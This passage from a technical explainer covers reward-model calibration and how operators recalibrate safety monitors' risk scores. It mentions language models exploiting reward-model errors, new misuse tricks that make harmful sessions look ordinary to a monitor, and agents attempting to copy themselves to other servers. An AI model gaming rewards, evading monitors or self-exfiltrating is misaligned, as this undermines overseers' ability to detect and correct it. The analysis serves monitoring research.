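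Accuracy matters more as training continues. With an imperfect reward model, true quality leveled off sooner and sometimes fell, because the language model learned to exploit the reward model's mistakes. High variance can't make up for a bad ranking. In a second experiment with four public reward models, the least accurate on a standard benchmark had the highest variance for every language model tested. Training with that reward model produced the largest increase in the reward it assigned, but true quality did not rise to match. The best reward model also varied by language model, because variance depends on the answers a language model tends to write.

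Applying a strictly increasing function to the rewards does not change which answer best-of-N selects, but it can speed up or slow down reinforcement learning. A developer who tests a reward model only on how well it ranks answers would not notice this effect on training.

### Percentiles within a prompt

One way to remove the arbitrary constants is to replace each reward with its standing among other answers to the same prompt. *InfAlign* (Balashankar, Sun and colleagues, 2025) does this by computing the chance that an answer gets a higher reward than one the original model would write for the same prompt, with ties counting half. An answer that beats 90% of the original model's answers gets 0.9, whatever the raw rewards were. The paper calls this a "calibrated reward", although it is not calibration in the usual sense.

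A prompt's constant and the spread of its rewards don't affect these percentiles. But the percentiles also erase real differences in quality between answers to different prompts. If the original model wrote each answer in the example equally often, the best answer to the hard prompt would get 0.83 and the best answer to the easy prompt 0.75. The hard prompt's answer is bad, but it would still score higher because it ranks above two other answers, while the easy prompt's good answer ranks above only one.

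Balashankar and colleagues use the percentiles for training, where this loss matters less. They then adjust the percentiles to suit how people will use the trained model. The model's best answers matter most if a developer plans to generate many and pick the best, while its worst answers matter most if attackers may try many times and keep the most harmful one. In tests on helpfulness, harmlessness and summarizing, the method improved win rates under these conditions by 3% to 8% over other training methods.

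The gain is only weak evidence that raw rewards have inconsistent scales across prompts. Adding a constant to all of a prompt's rewards does not change the goal of reinforcement learning, so removing such constants can't explain the gain. Balashankar and colleagues also prove that the percentile is the right reward for maximizing the ordinary win rate, even if the raw rewards are perfect. Some of the gain may therefore come from training for the quantity that the test measures.

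### Comparing answers to different prompts

Labelers could instead compare an answer to one prompt with an answer to another, which would link the two prompts' constants. Preprints from 2024, including the one by Sun and colleagues, introduced this idea to reward modeling. Sun and colleagues argue that a reward model doesn't need accurate preference probabilities as long as it has *order consistency*, which means that the truly better of any two answers gets the higher reward, even if the answers belong to different prompts. This is a much stronger requirement than correct order within each prompt.

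Their proof that a trained reward model approaches the true rewards "up to an additive constant" also allows comparisons between prompts. With such comparisons, the constant can be the same for every prompt. If every comparison stays within one prompt, the constant can vary from prompt to prompt, as in the example.

Sun and colleagues trained reward models on both kinds of comparison, using answers from six language models and prompts about helpfulness and harmlessness. A stronger reward model, with random errors added, replaced human labelers. Each trained reward model then chose the best of 500 answers to each test prompt. Those trained on comparisons across prompts chose substantially better answers.

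Comparing answers to different prompts seems to help mainly because the labels are more accurate. Two answers by one model to the same prompt are often about equally good, so labelers make many mistakes. In the researchers' model of labeling, the chance of a correct label grows with the difference in quality. Under one setting, about 67% of labels are correct, rising to 84% if the variance in quality is ten times as large. Answers to different prompts differ more in quality on average, so labelers make fewer mistakes when comparing them.

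To test this explanation, the researchers scored ten answers to each prompt and built training pairs in two ways. When they paired the two middle answers, comparisons within a prompt often produced reward models of little use, and comparisons across prompts helped a lot. When they paired the best answer with the worst, comparisons across prompts made little difference. Randomly chosen pairs were about as similar as the middle ones, so the problem is probably common in practice.

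This is good evidence about ranking but not about the level, because the test only involved choosing among answers to the same prompt. The labels are also easier to get from a reward model than from people. A reward model can compare a poem with tax advice by comparing their scores, but a person may have no clear opinion about which is better. If the labeling model learned from comparisons within prompts, the constant it adds to all scores for a given prompt may be arbitrary, and the new model would copy it.

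Sun and colleagues also tried an ordinary classifier that predicts from a single answer whether it won its comparison. It did better than the Bradley-Terry model when many labels were wrong, but worse when fewer than 10% were. The classifier's score does have a fixed level, but its meaning depends on which answers were compared. If answers are compared only with others to the same prompt, half of the answers to every prompt win, so a set of terrible answers has the same average score as a set of excellent ones.

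Even perfect comparisons across prompts don't determine the absolute level of the rewards, because adding 5 to every reward changes no comparison. A developer can still use the rewards to pick the best 30% of a pool of answers, but not to refuse when every answer is bad, because comparisons between answers don't show where acceptable quality begins.

### Letting people reject every answer

Rho and Lee (2025), in *Best of mini-N in-loop Sampling*, add the missing information by giving labelers a third option, which is to reject both answers. They set the reward for rejecting to 0. The probability that a labeler chooses answer A is then

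e^(reward of A) ÷ (1 + e^(reward of A) + e^(reward of B))

and the probability of rejecting both is 1 divided by the same sum. Take the first two answers to the hard prompt in the example, with qualities −1 and −2, and the two answers to the easy prompt, with qualities 2 and 1.

| | Chooses the better answer | Chooses the worse answer | Rejects both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hard prompt | 24% | 9% | 67% |
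| Easy prompt | 67% | 24% | 9% |

Among labelers who choose an answer, 73% pick the better one in both cases, so ordinary comparisons would look identical, but the share of rejections differs. Adding a constant to both rewards would now change the predicted share of rejections, and the training loss would rise if that prediction got worse.

A reward above 0 means that a labeler is more likely to accept the answer than to reject it. The standard can vary with the prompt, since people may tolerate a small error in a story but not in a medical dose. A reward of 0 corresponds to only a 50% chance of acceptance, which may be too low. If a refusal does an operator a tenth as much harm as a bad answer, then under the cost-loss rule the operator should require a 90% chance of acceptance, or a reward of about 2.2. This calculation assumes that the acceptance probabilities are calibrated.

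The share of rejections in the training data has to match how often labelers rejected both answers. Suppose they reject both 20% of the time and choose each answer 40% of the time, and a developer rebalances the data so that each outcome makes up a third. By Rho and Lee's formula, every reward then falls by 0.69, and answers that people would narrowly accept appear unacceptable. Deleting the rejections removes the zero point. Rho and Lee note that an earlier data set, HelpSteer2-Preference, let labelers mark both answers as invalid, but its creators left those cases out of training.

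Best-of-N selection makes it harder to judge whether an answer is good enough, for the same reason that repeated checks of a harmless agent raise the chance of a false alarm. If the reward model mistakenly scores 5% of bad answers above 0, the chance that at least one of 32 independent bad answers scores above 0 is 81%, and the developer will use the one with the highest score.

Rho and Lee tested this with a small language model that was supposed to write positive continuations of film reviews. A sentiment classifier with added random noise stood in for the labelers. As N rose from 1 to 32, average quality improved, but the number of unacceptable answers the system accepted rose from 104 to 210.

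Their remedy is to raise the cut-off as the number of answers grows. They collect rewards for answers to prompts on which the language model almost always fails, then choose the cut-off so that the best of N such answers passes no more often than a single one would with a cut-off of 0. In the 5% example, only about 0.16% of single answers may exceed the cut-off for N = 32. In the experiment, the cut-off was 0.26 for four answers and 0.75 for 32.

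The system generated 16 answers, stopped if the best one passed, and otherwise generated 16 more. This reduced false acceptances by 70%, from 210 to 63. The share of unacceptable answers that got through fell from 54% to 16%, while average quality, on a scale from −1 to 1, fell only from 0.486 to 0.466. The test was easy in some respects, because sentiment is simple to score and the simulated labelers chose exactly as the reward model assumed. Human labelers may disagree about what is acceptable, and their standards may change.

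### Ratings of single answers

Ratings can also set the level of the reward, because each one describes a single answer. *WILDREWARD* (Peng, Qi and colleagues, 2026) took its ratings from users' replies in real chatbot conversations. A language model graded these replies from explicit rejection (1) to explicit satisfaction (4), and the researchers dropped neutral ones. They trained a reward model on about 186,000 answers using *ordinal regression*, which treats the grades as ordered but does not assume equal steps between them. The reward is the average of the grades, weighted by the probability the model assigns to each.

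On a test of 948 answers to different prompts, the new model had a higher AUROC than several Bradley-Terry reward models at separating well-received answers from badly received ones. This test is more relevant to a fixed cut-off than accuracy in comparing answers to the same prompt. But it probably favored the new model, because the test labels came from the same source as that model's training labels. A model can also score well by recognizing the kinds of prompt that tend to leave users unhappy, without judging the answers.

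Peng and colleagues measured preference calibration separately. Their model had an expected calibration error (ECE) of 2.8%, compared with 8.8% for an older reward model, ArmoRM. They calculated both figures after applying a correction they had fitted on half of the comparisons, so the figures do not show how well calibrated the raw rewards were.

User satisfaction is also a questionable standard for safety. People often complained when a chatbot had rightly refused a request, so Peng and colleagues corrected 572 such labels. When they trained a smaller version of their reward model without these corrections, its accuracy fell from 90.4% to 28.5% on tests where refusing was right and rose from 72.0% to 97.0% where answering was right. A few hundred labels had apparently changed how the model scored refusals in general.

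*Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) combines comparisons with a small number of ratings. Its reward model gives each answer a probability for every score from 1 to 9. Comparisons alone don't show how good an answer is, because scores of 2 and 1 fit a preference as well as scores of 9 and 8. The researchers therefore labeled answers as bad, normal or good and trained the model to score them 1 to 3, 4 to 6 or 7 to 9, respectively.

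They tested calibration by measuring how well the model's probabilities for these three categories matched checked labels. The ECE was 26.7% for the starting language model, 10.6% after training on comparisons alone and 5.2% with the quality labels. The drop to 10.6% suggests that comparisons can help a model estimate the level of quality in practice, perhaps because the language model already associates higher numbers with better answers.

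The quality labels did not consistently improve the ranking. With them, the 32-billion-parameter model's accuracy fell from 91.3% to 88.9% on the benchmark RewardBench but rose from 66.1% to 67.3% on a benchmark of factual correctness. The researchers suspect that the labels, which an AI model wrote and people only roughly corrected, were less reliable for questions without a clear right answer. In another test, the model with quality labels scored 100 excellent answers mostly between 7 and 9 and 100 poor ones mostly between 1 and 3. Experts had picked those answers as clear cases, but a rule for refusing depends most on the answers in between.

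## Recalibration and what it needs

If a score ranks cases well but misstates their risk, a developer can correct its numbers without retraining the model. For the three-group monitor, the best possible correction cuts the Brier score by more than two thirds. But that correction uses each group's true harm rate, which an operator doesn't know and has to estimate from labeled cases. The estimates also have to hold for cases that arrive later.

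### Three corrections learned from labels

Temperature scaling and Platt scaling work on the log-odds of a probability p, log(p ÷ (1 − p)), instead of on p itself. A probability of 0.5 has log-odds of 0, while 0.95 has 2.94 and 0.05 has −2.94.

Temperature scaling multiplies all log-odds by one positive number k:

new log-odds = k × old log-odds

Temperature scaling multiplies the log-odds of every probability by a constant k, which is 1 divided by the temperature. A k below 1 moves every probability towards 0.5, and a k above 1 moves them away from it. The developer chooses the k that gives the best logarithmic score on the labeled cases. The cases stay in the same order, and no new ties appear. The method assumes that the score is too confident or too cautious by the same factor everywhere. *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Guo, Pleiss and colleagues, 2017) reports that it worked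 well on image and document classifiers that were mostly overconfident.

Temperature scaling suits rare harm less well, because a probability of 0.5 always stays at 0.5. *The Well-Tempered Classifier* (Mattei and Loureiro, 2026) proves that it is the only linear correction that never changes which outcome has the highest predicted probability. For the three-group monitor, the best k is 2.05. This lowers group A's stated risk from 5% to 0.24%, a large improvement for 9,000 sessions, but raises group C's from 95% to 99.8%, although its true risk is 55%.

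Platt scaling adds a constant, which can lower every risk at once:

new log-odds = a × old log-odds + b

Here the best values are a = 1.15 and b = −3.03. Platt scaling assumes that the true log-odds are a linear function of the stated ones, which is nearly right for this monitor. *Probability calibration*, a page in the documentation for the scikit-learn software library, warns that the method can work poorly when one kind of case is far rarer than the other. It also says that the method preserves the ranking, which is true as long as a is positive. If a monitor ranks cases backwards, the best a is negative and the correction reverses the order.

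Isotonic regression assumes only that a higher score never means a lower risk, so the relationship need not be a straight line. The developer sorts the labeled cases by score and starts with the observed harm rate at each score. Wherever a higher score has a lower harm rate than the score before it, the method merges the two and gives both the average rate across their combined cases. It repeats this until the rates never fall as the score rises.

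| Group | Stated risk | Temperature scaling | Platt scaling | Isotonic regression | True risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5% | 0.24% | 0.16% | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| B | 40% | 30% | 2.9% | 4% | 4% |
| C | 95% | 99.8% | 59% | 55% | 55% |

Isotonic regression gets every group right in this table because it had labels for all 10,000 sessions. If only 200 randomly chosen sessions were labeled, there would be a 40% chance that none of the harmful sessions among them came from group A or B. The method would then give both groups a risk of zero, and this tie would lower the AUROC on later sessions from 0.932 to 0.773. The drop would not show up in the labeled sample. *Classifier Calibration with ROC-Regularized Isotonic Regression* (2023) proves that, on the data used for fitting, the ROC curve after isotonic regression is the convex hull of the original curve, which never lies below the original.

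*CalArena* (Berta, Holzmüller and colleagues, 2026) compared dozens of correction methods in nearly 2,000 experiments with image classifiers and models for tabular data. Correction helped a great deal on images, but on older kinds of tabular model, no method consistently beat leaving the probabilities alone. For yes-or-no questions, Platt scaling was among the best methods when applied to log-odds, but it made the older tabular models worse when applied directly to probabilities. Methods that put scores into bins often worsened the Brier score while lowering the expected calibration error (ECE), so a developer who checked only the ECE would have chosen badly. The experiments did not include language models, and the repair trials on guard models, which are language models, gave mixed results.

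### Correcting for a changed base rate

Suppose the operator has corrected the three-group monitor while 1% of sessions are harmful, and the share then falls to 0.1%. The usual correction multiplies the odds of harm for every session by the same number:

new odds = old odds × (odds at the new base rate ÷ odds at the old base rate)

For group C, the old odds are 0.55 ÷ 0.45, or 1.222. The multiplier is (0.001 ÷ 0.999) ÷ (0.01 ÷ 0.99), or 0.0991. The new odds are 0.121, which is a probability of 0.121 ÷ 1.121, or 10.8%. Group B's risk falls from 4% to 0.41% and group A's from 0.1% to 0.01%. The groups stay in the same order with no ties, so the AUROC is still 0.932.

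Dividing every risk by ten would be simpler, but it would give group C a risk of 5.5%, about half the true figure. Tripling every risk after harm had tripled would give group C an impossible risk of 165%. Tasche (2025), in *Recalibrating Binary Probabilistic Classifiers*, notes that the odds formula is popular with lenders partly because it avoids this problem. Lenders often have an estimate of how many borrowers will default but can't yet know which ones.

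Tasche also shows that a new base rate alone does not determine the right correction, because many corrections produce the same average. The odds formula assumes *label shift*, which means that the spread of scores stays the same among harmful sessions and among harmless ones. Dividing by ten assumes that each group keeps its size while its risk falls tenfold. An operator can compare these assumptions without labels by counting the sessions in group C. Under label shift, the group shrinks from 100 sessions in 10,000 to about 51, but under the other assumption it stays at 100.

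The formula also requires calibrated input probabilities. Applied to group C's original stated risk of 95%, it gives 65% instead of 10.8%. The standard method for estimating the new base rate from unlabeled scores has the same requirement, as Alexandari, Kundaje and Shrikumar (2019) point out in *Maximum Likelihood with Bias-Corrected Calibration is Hard-To-Beat at Label Shift Adaptation*. They found the method hard to beat once they had calibrated the classifier, but with Jev's uncorrected probabilities it made classifications worse.

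### When a new kind of misuse appears

Suppose again that 1% of sessions are harmful, but half of the 100 harmful ones use a new trick that makes them look ordinary, so the monitor puts all 50 of those in group A. The other 50 divide among the groups as before.

| Group | Risk before | Risk after |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.1% | 0.6% |
| B | 4% | 2% |
| C | 55% | 38% |

The base rate has not changed, so the odds formula would leave every risk unchanged. No other multiplier would work either, because it would move all the risks in the same direction, while group A's risk has risen and the other two groups' risks have fallen.

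An operator who watched only the scores would see that group C had shrunk from 100 sessions to about 73. If they assumed label shift, they would wrongly conclude that harm had halved. Correcting for this supposed fall would lower group A's estimated risk to 0.05%, a twelfth of the true figure.

The AUROC has fallen from 0.932 to 0.69. Tasche observes that a change in AUROC rules out label shift, but the operator needs new labels to measure the drop. According to *Shift Happens* (2021), changes in how cases relate to their labels are generally hard to correct because nobody knows in advance what form they will take. *A Decision-Support Audit Protocol for Supervision Drift in Proxy-Labeled Credit-Risk Prediction* (2026) treats a changed base rate as one possible cause of miscalibration and tests for it before accepting it. Testing first also makes sense for misuse, because attackers have a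 reason to look for tricks that the monitor scores low.

### Why relabeling cannot add information

All of these corrections use only the score, so two sessions with the same score always get the same corrected risk. A correction can merge groups of sessions but cannot split one, so it cannot raise resolution, as Bröcker proved. Any improvement in the Brier score must therefore come from better calibration, and Berta and colleagues use this fact to judge correction methods.

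The operator can use other facts about the sessions to split a group. Suppose 100 of the 900 sessions in group B have access to a production database, and 30 of those are harmful, compared with six of the other 800. Replacing the group's single risk of 4% with separate risks of 30% and 0.75% raises the monitor's resolution from 0.00307 to 0.00383. If a check costs 1 and a missed harmful session costs 10, the operator should also check the 100 sessions with database access. This reduces the total cost from 550 to 350, which no correction of the original score could have achieved.

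Perez-Lebel, Varoquaux and colleagues (2025), in *Decision from Suboptimal Classifiers*, proved that using the corrected probability with the right cut-off gives the best decisions possible from the score alone. They also tested six language models on 14 hate-speech data sets. Isotonic regression improved decisions more than the other recalibration methods, including more elaborate ones. Berta and colleagues had found smoother methods better, but they measured the Brier score on other kinds of data, so neither result settles which method an operator should use.

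Methods that also used the text produced larger gains. The researchers retrained the last layer of each model, or trained a second model on both the text and the first model's probability. One version of the second approach took about ten million times as much computing time as isotonic regression. Extra information helps most when a group's corrected risk is close to the cut-off, because such a group is likely to contain some cases that belong above it and some that belong below.

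### How many labels a correction needs

Suppose reviewers label n sessions from one group and find no harmful ones. The calculation that gave the sample sizes for false-alarm quotas also limits the group's risk p. At 95% confidence, the largest plausible p is the one for which

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

If none of n sampled sessions is harmful, the 95% upper confidence limit on the risk is about 3 ÷ n when n is large. After 300 harmless sessions, the risk could still be as high as 1%. Showing with the same confidence that it is no more than 0.1% takes about 3,000 sessions, all of them harmless.

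Even 3,000 labels will usually not be enough if the risk is close to the limit. Group A's true risk is 0.1%, so a sample of 3,000 would contain three harmful sessions on average, with only a 5% chance of containing none. Showing that the risk is below 0.2% is more realistic and takes about 6,000 labels, assuming the sample contains the expected six harmful sessions.

Group C needs far fewer labels, because 100 are enough to estimate a risk of 55% to within about 10 percentage points. But only one session in a hundred is in group C, so a simple random sample would need 10,000 sessions to include 100 from that group. Operators can avoid this by sampling each group separately, which does not bias the estimated harm rates within the groups.

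scikit-learn suggests isotonic regression when there are more than about 1,000 labeled cases. Where harm is rare, that number is misleading, since 1,000 random sessions would include only about ten harmful ones. Platt scaling has just two numbers to estimate and needs fewer labels, but it gets by with them because it assumes a straight line where it has no data.

Temperature scaling can fail badly on a small sample. Mattei and Loureiro show that if every labeled case falls on the correct side of 0.5, the logarithmic score keeps improving as k grows, so the method pushes every probability to 0 or 1. A sample of 100 sessions from group A has a 90% chance of containing no harmful ones. Fitting a temperature to a sample with no harmful sessions would turn a true risk of one in a thousand into a stated risk of zero. One remedy is to cap k at 1, so that the correction can't make a score more confident.

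When nobody has yet observed a harm, labels can only put an upper bound on its risk. If an operator has examined 10,000 randomly chosen sessions and no agent has ever tried to copy itself to another server, the risk could be zero or as high as 0.03%. Over a million sessions, that is anywhere from zero to 300 attempts. Picking a single figure within that range requires an assumption, such as how quickly risk falls as the score falls. The bound also applies only to agents and users like those in the sample, so it is weak evidence about a more capable model.

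### One correction for different groups

A correction that is right on average can be wrong for particular kinds of case. *Beyond Uncertainty* (Pham, Cao and Huynh, 2026) gives an example from surgical video, in which a neural network outlines the instruments and a monitor scores each frame for the risk that the outline is wrong. The researchers added blur, noise and other damage to the test frames at five levels of severity. They first used one cut-off for all frames, aiming to miss 10% of the failures, and then a separate cut-off for each level.

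| Severity of damage | Failures missed, one cut-off | Failures missed, separate cut-offs |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (mildest) | 50.5% | 9.3% |
| 2 | 22.5% | 10.1% |
| 3 | 9.2% | 9.9% |
| 4 | 6.1% | 10.0% |
| 5 | 5.2% | 9.9% |
| All | 10.0% | 9.9% |

The single cut-off met its overall target despite missing half of the failures in mildly damaged frames (severity 1), because few failures happened there. Based on the figures in the table, at most about 11% of all failures were at severity 1.

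Separate cut-offs evened out the misses but raised false alarms from 17.6% to 34.2% of correctly outlined frames, and from 12.8% to 58.7% at severity 1. The monitor ranked frames less well within that level (AUROC 0.807) than across all damaged frames (0.946). A lower cut-off catches more failures but does not improve the ranking. The researchers also knew how severe the damage was because they had added it themselves, whereas a hospital would have to estimate it from the video.

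This study adjusted cut-offs, not probabilities, but averaging can hide errors in probabilities in the same way, as it did for Jev. A separate correction for each group can fix the level of risk within every group. It can also change the overall order, because two cases with the same score may now get different risks. This is an improvement if the groups really differ, since group membership is extra information. However, each group needs its own labels, so confirming a risk of 0.1% or less in five groups would take about 15,000 harmless sessions instead of 3,000.

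Separate cut-offs do not always close the gap. Guo and colleagues compared Jev and another AI judge with human labels on answers that four language models had given to harmful requests. Both judges' agreement with the human labels was about 0.81 overall, on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect. On GPT-3.5's answers, Jev scored only 0.67 and the other judge 0.79, although the two had the same AUROC. Even the best possible cut-off would have raised Jev's score only to 0.69.

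### After a model update

Guo, Pleiss and colleagues assume that the labeled cases and the later ones come from the same population. A model update can break this assumption in two ways. If the developer replaces only the monitor, the old labels are still valid, so the developer can score the same sessions with the new monitor and fit a new correction without further review. If the developer replaces the agent, the old sessions show how the previous agent behaved, so reviewers have to label new ones.

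Pham and colleagues show how large the second kind of change can be. They applied a monitor trained on one outlining network to another, SAM2. By the stricter of their two definitions of failure, the first network failed on 6.9% of undamaged frames and SAM2 on 51.2%. The monitor still ranked SAM2's frames well, with an AUROC of 0.930. But even if the scores had kept the same distribution among failures and among successes, a score that meant a 10% risk of failure for the first network would mean a 61% risk for SAM2.

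The best signal also changed. A simple measure of the network's own uncertainty was no better than chance for the first network (AUROC 0.483), but for SAM2 it reached 0.988 and outperformed the monitor. After such a change, an operator who only updated the monitor's probabilities would still be relying on the weaker signal.

### Labels that come only from flagged cases

Reviewers usually label the cases a monitor has flagged. Suppose they label groups B and C of the three-group monitor but not group A. They find 91 harmful sessions among 1,000, a rate of 9.1%, while the rate over all sessions is 1%. If the operator fits Platt scaling to these labels, the corrected risks for B and C are exactly right, but the straight line through them gives group A a risk of 0.32%, three times the true figure. The labels from B and C could not reveal this error or a new kind of misuse in group A.

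*proxymate* describes a larger-scale example of the same problem at Meta. Experts had labeled about 42,000 of more than a million accounts on a messaging platform, mostly from a queue of suspicious ones, and 31.9% of the labeled accounts were scams. Reweighting the sample to resemble all accounts lowered the estimate to 3.0%. (Meta altered the published figures slightly for confidentiality, and the 3.0% is uncertain because a few accounts carried much of the weight.) Meta was considering three substitutes for expert review: larger-scale human review and two language-model classifiers. Without reweighting, prediction-powered inference gave an estimate of 10.7% with the larger-scale human review, because the method treats the labeled sample as representative. All three substitutes had seemed to work well on flagged accounts, but after reweighting they caught only 17% to 32% of scams, and Meta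 rejected them.

Reweighting works best when the operator knows how each session was selected for labeling. If reviewers choose sessions by score alone, the harm rate they find at each score they cover is accurate. If they also choose sessions because a user complained, those rates will be too high, since users complain more often when something has gone wrong. To correct the risk estimates for sessions the monitor does not flag, the operator has to send reviewers a random sample of them. In group A, those reviewers would read about 1,000 sessions for every harmful one they found.
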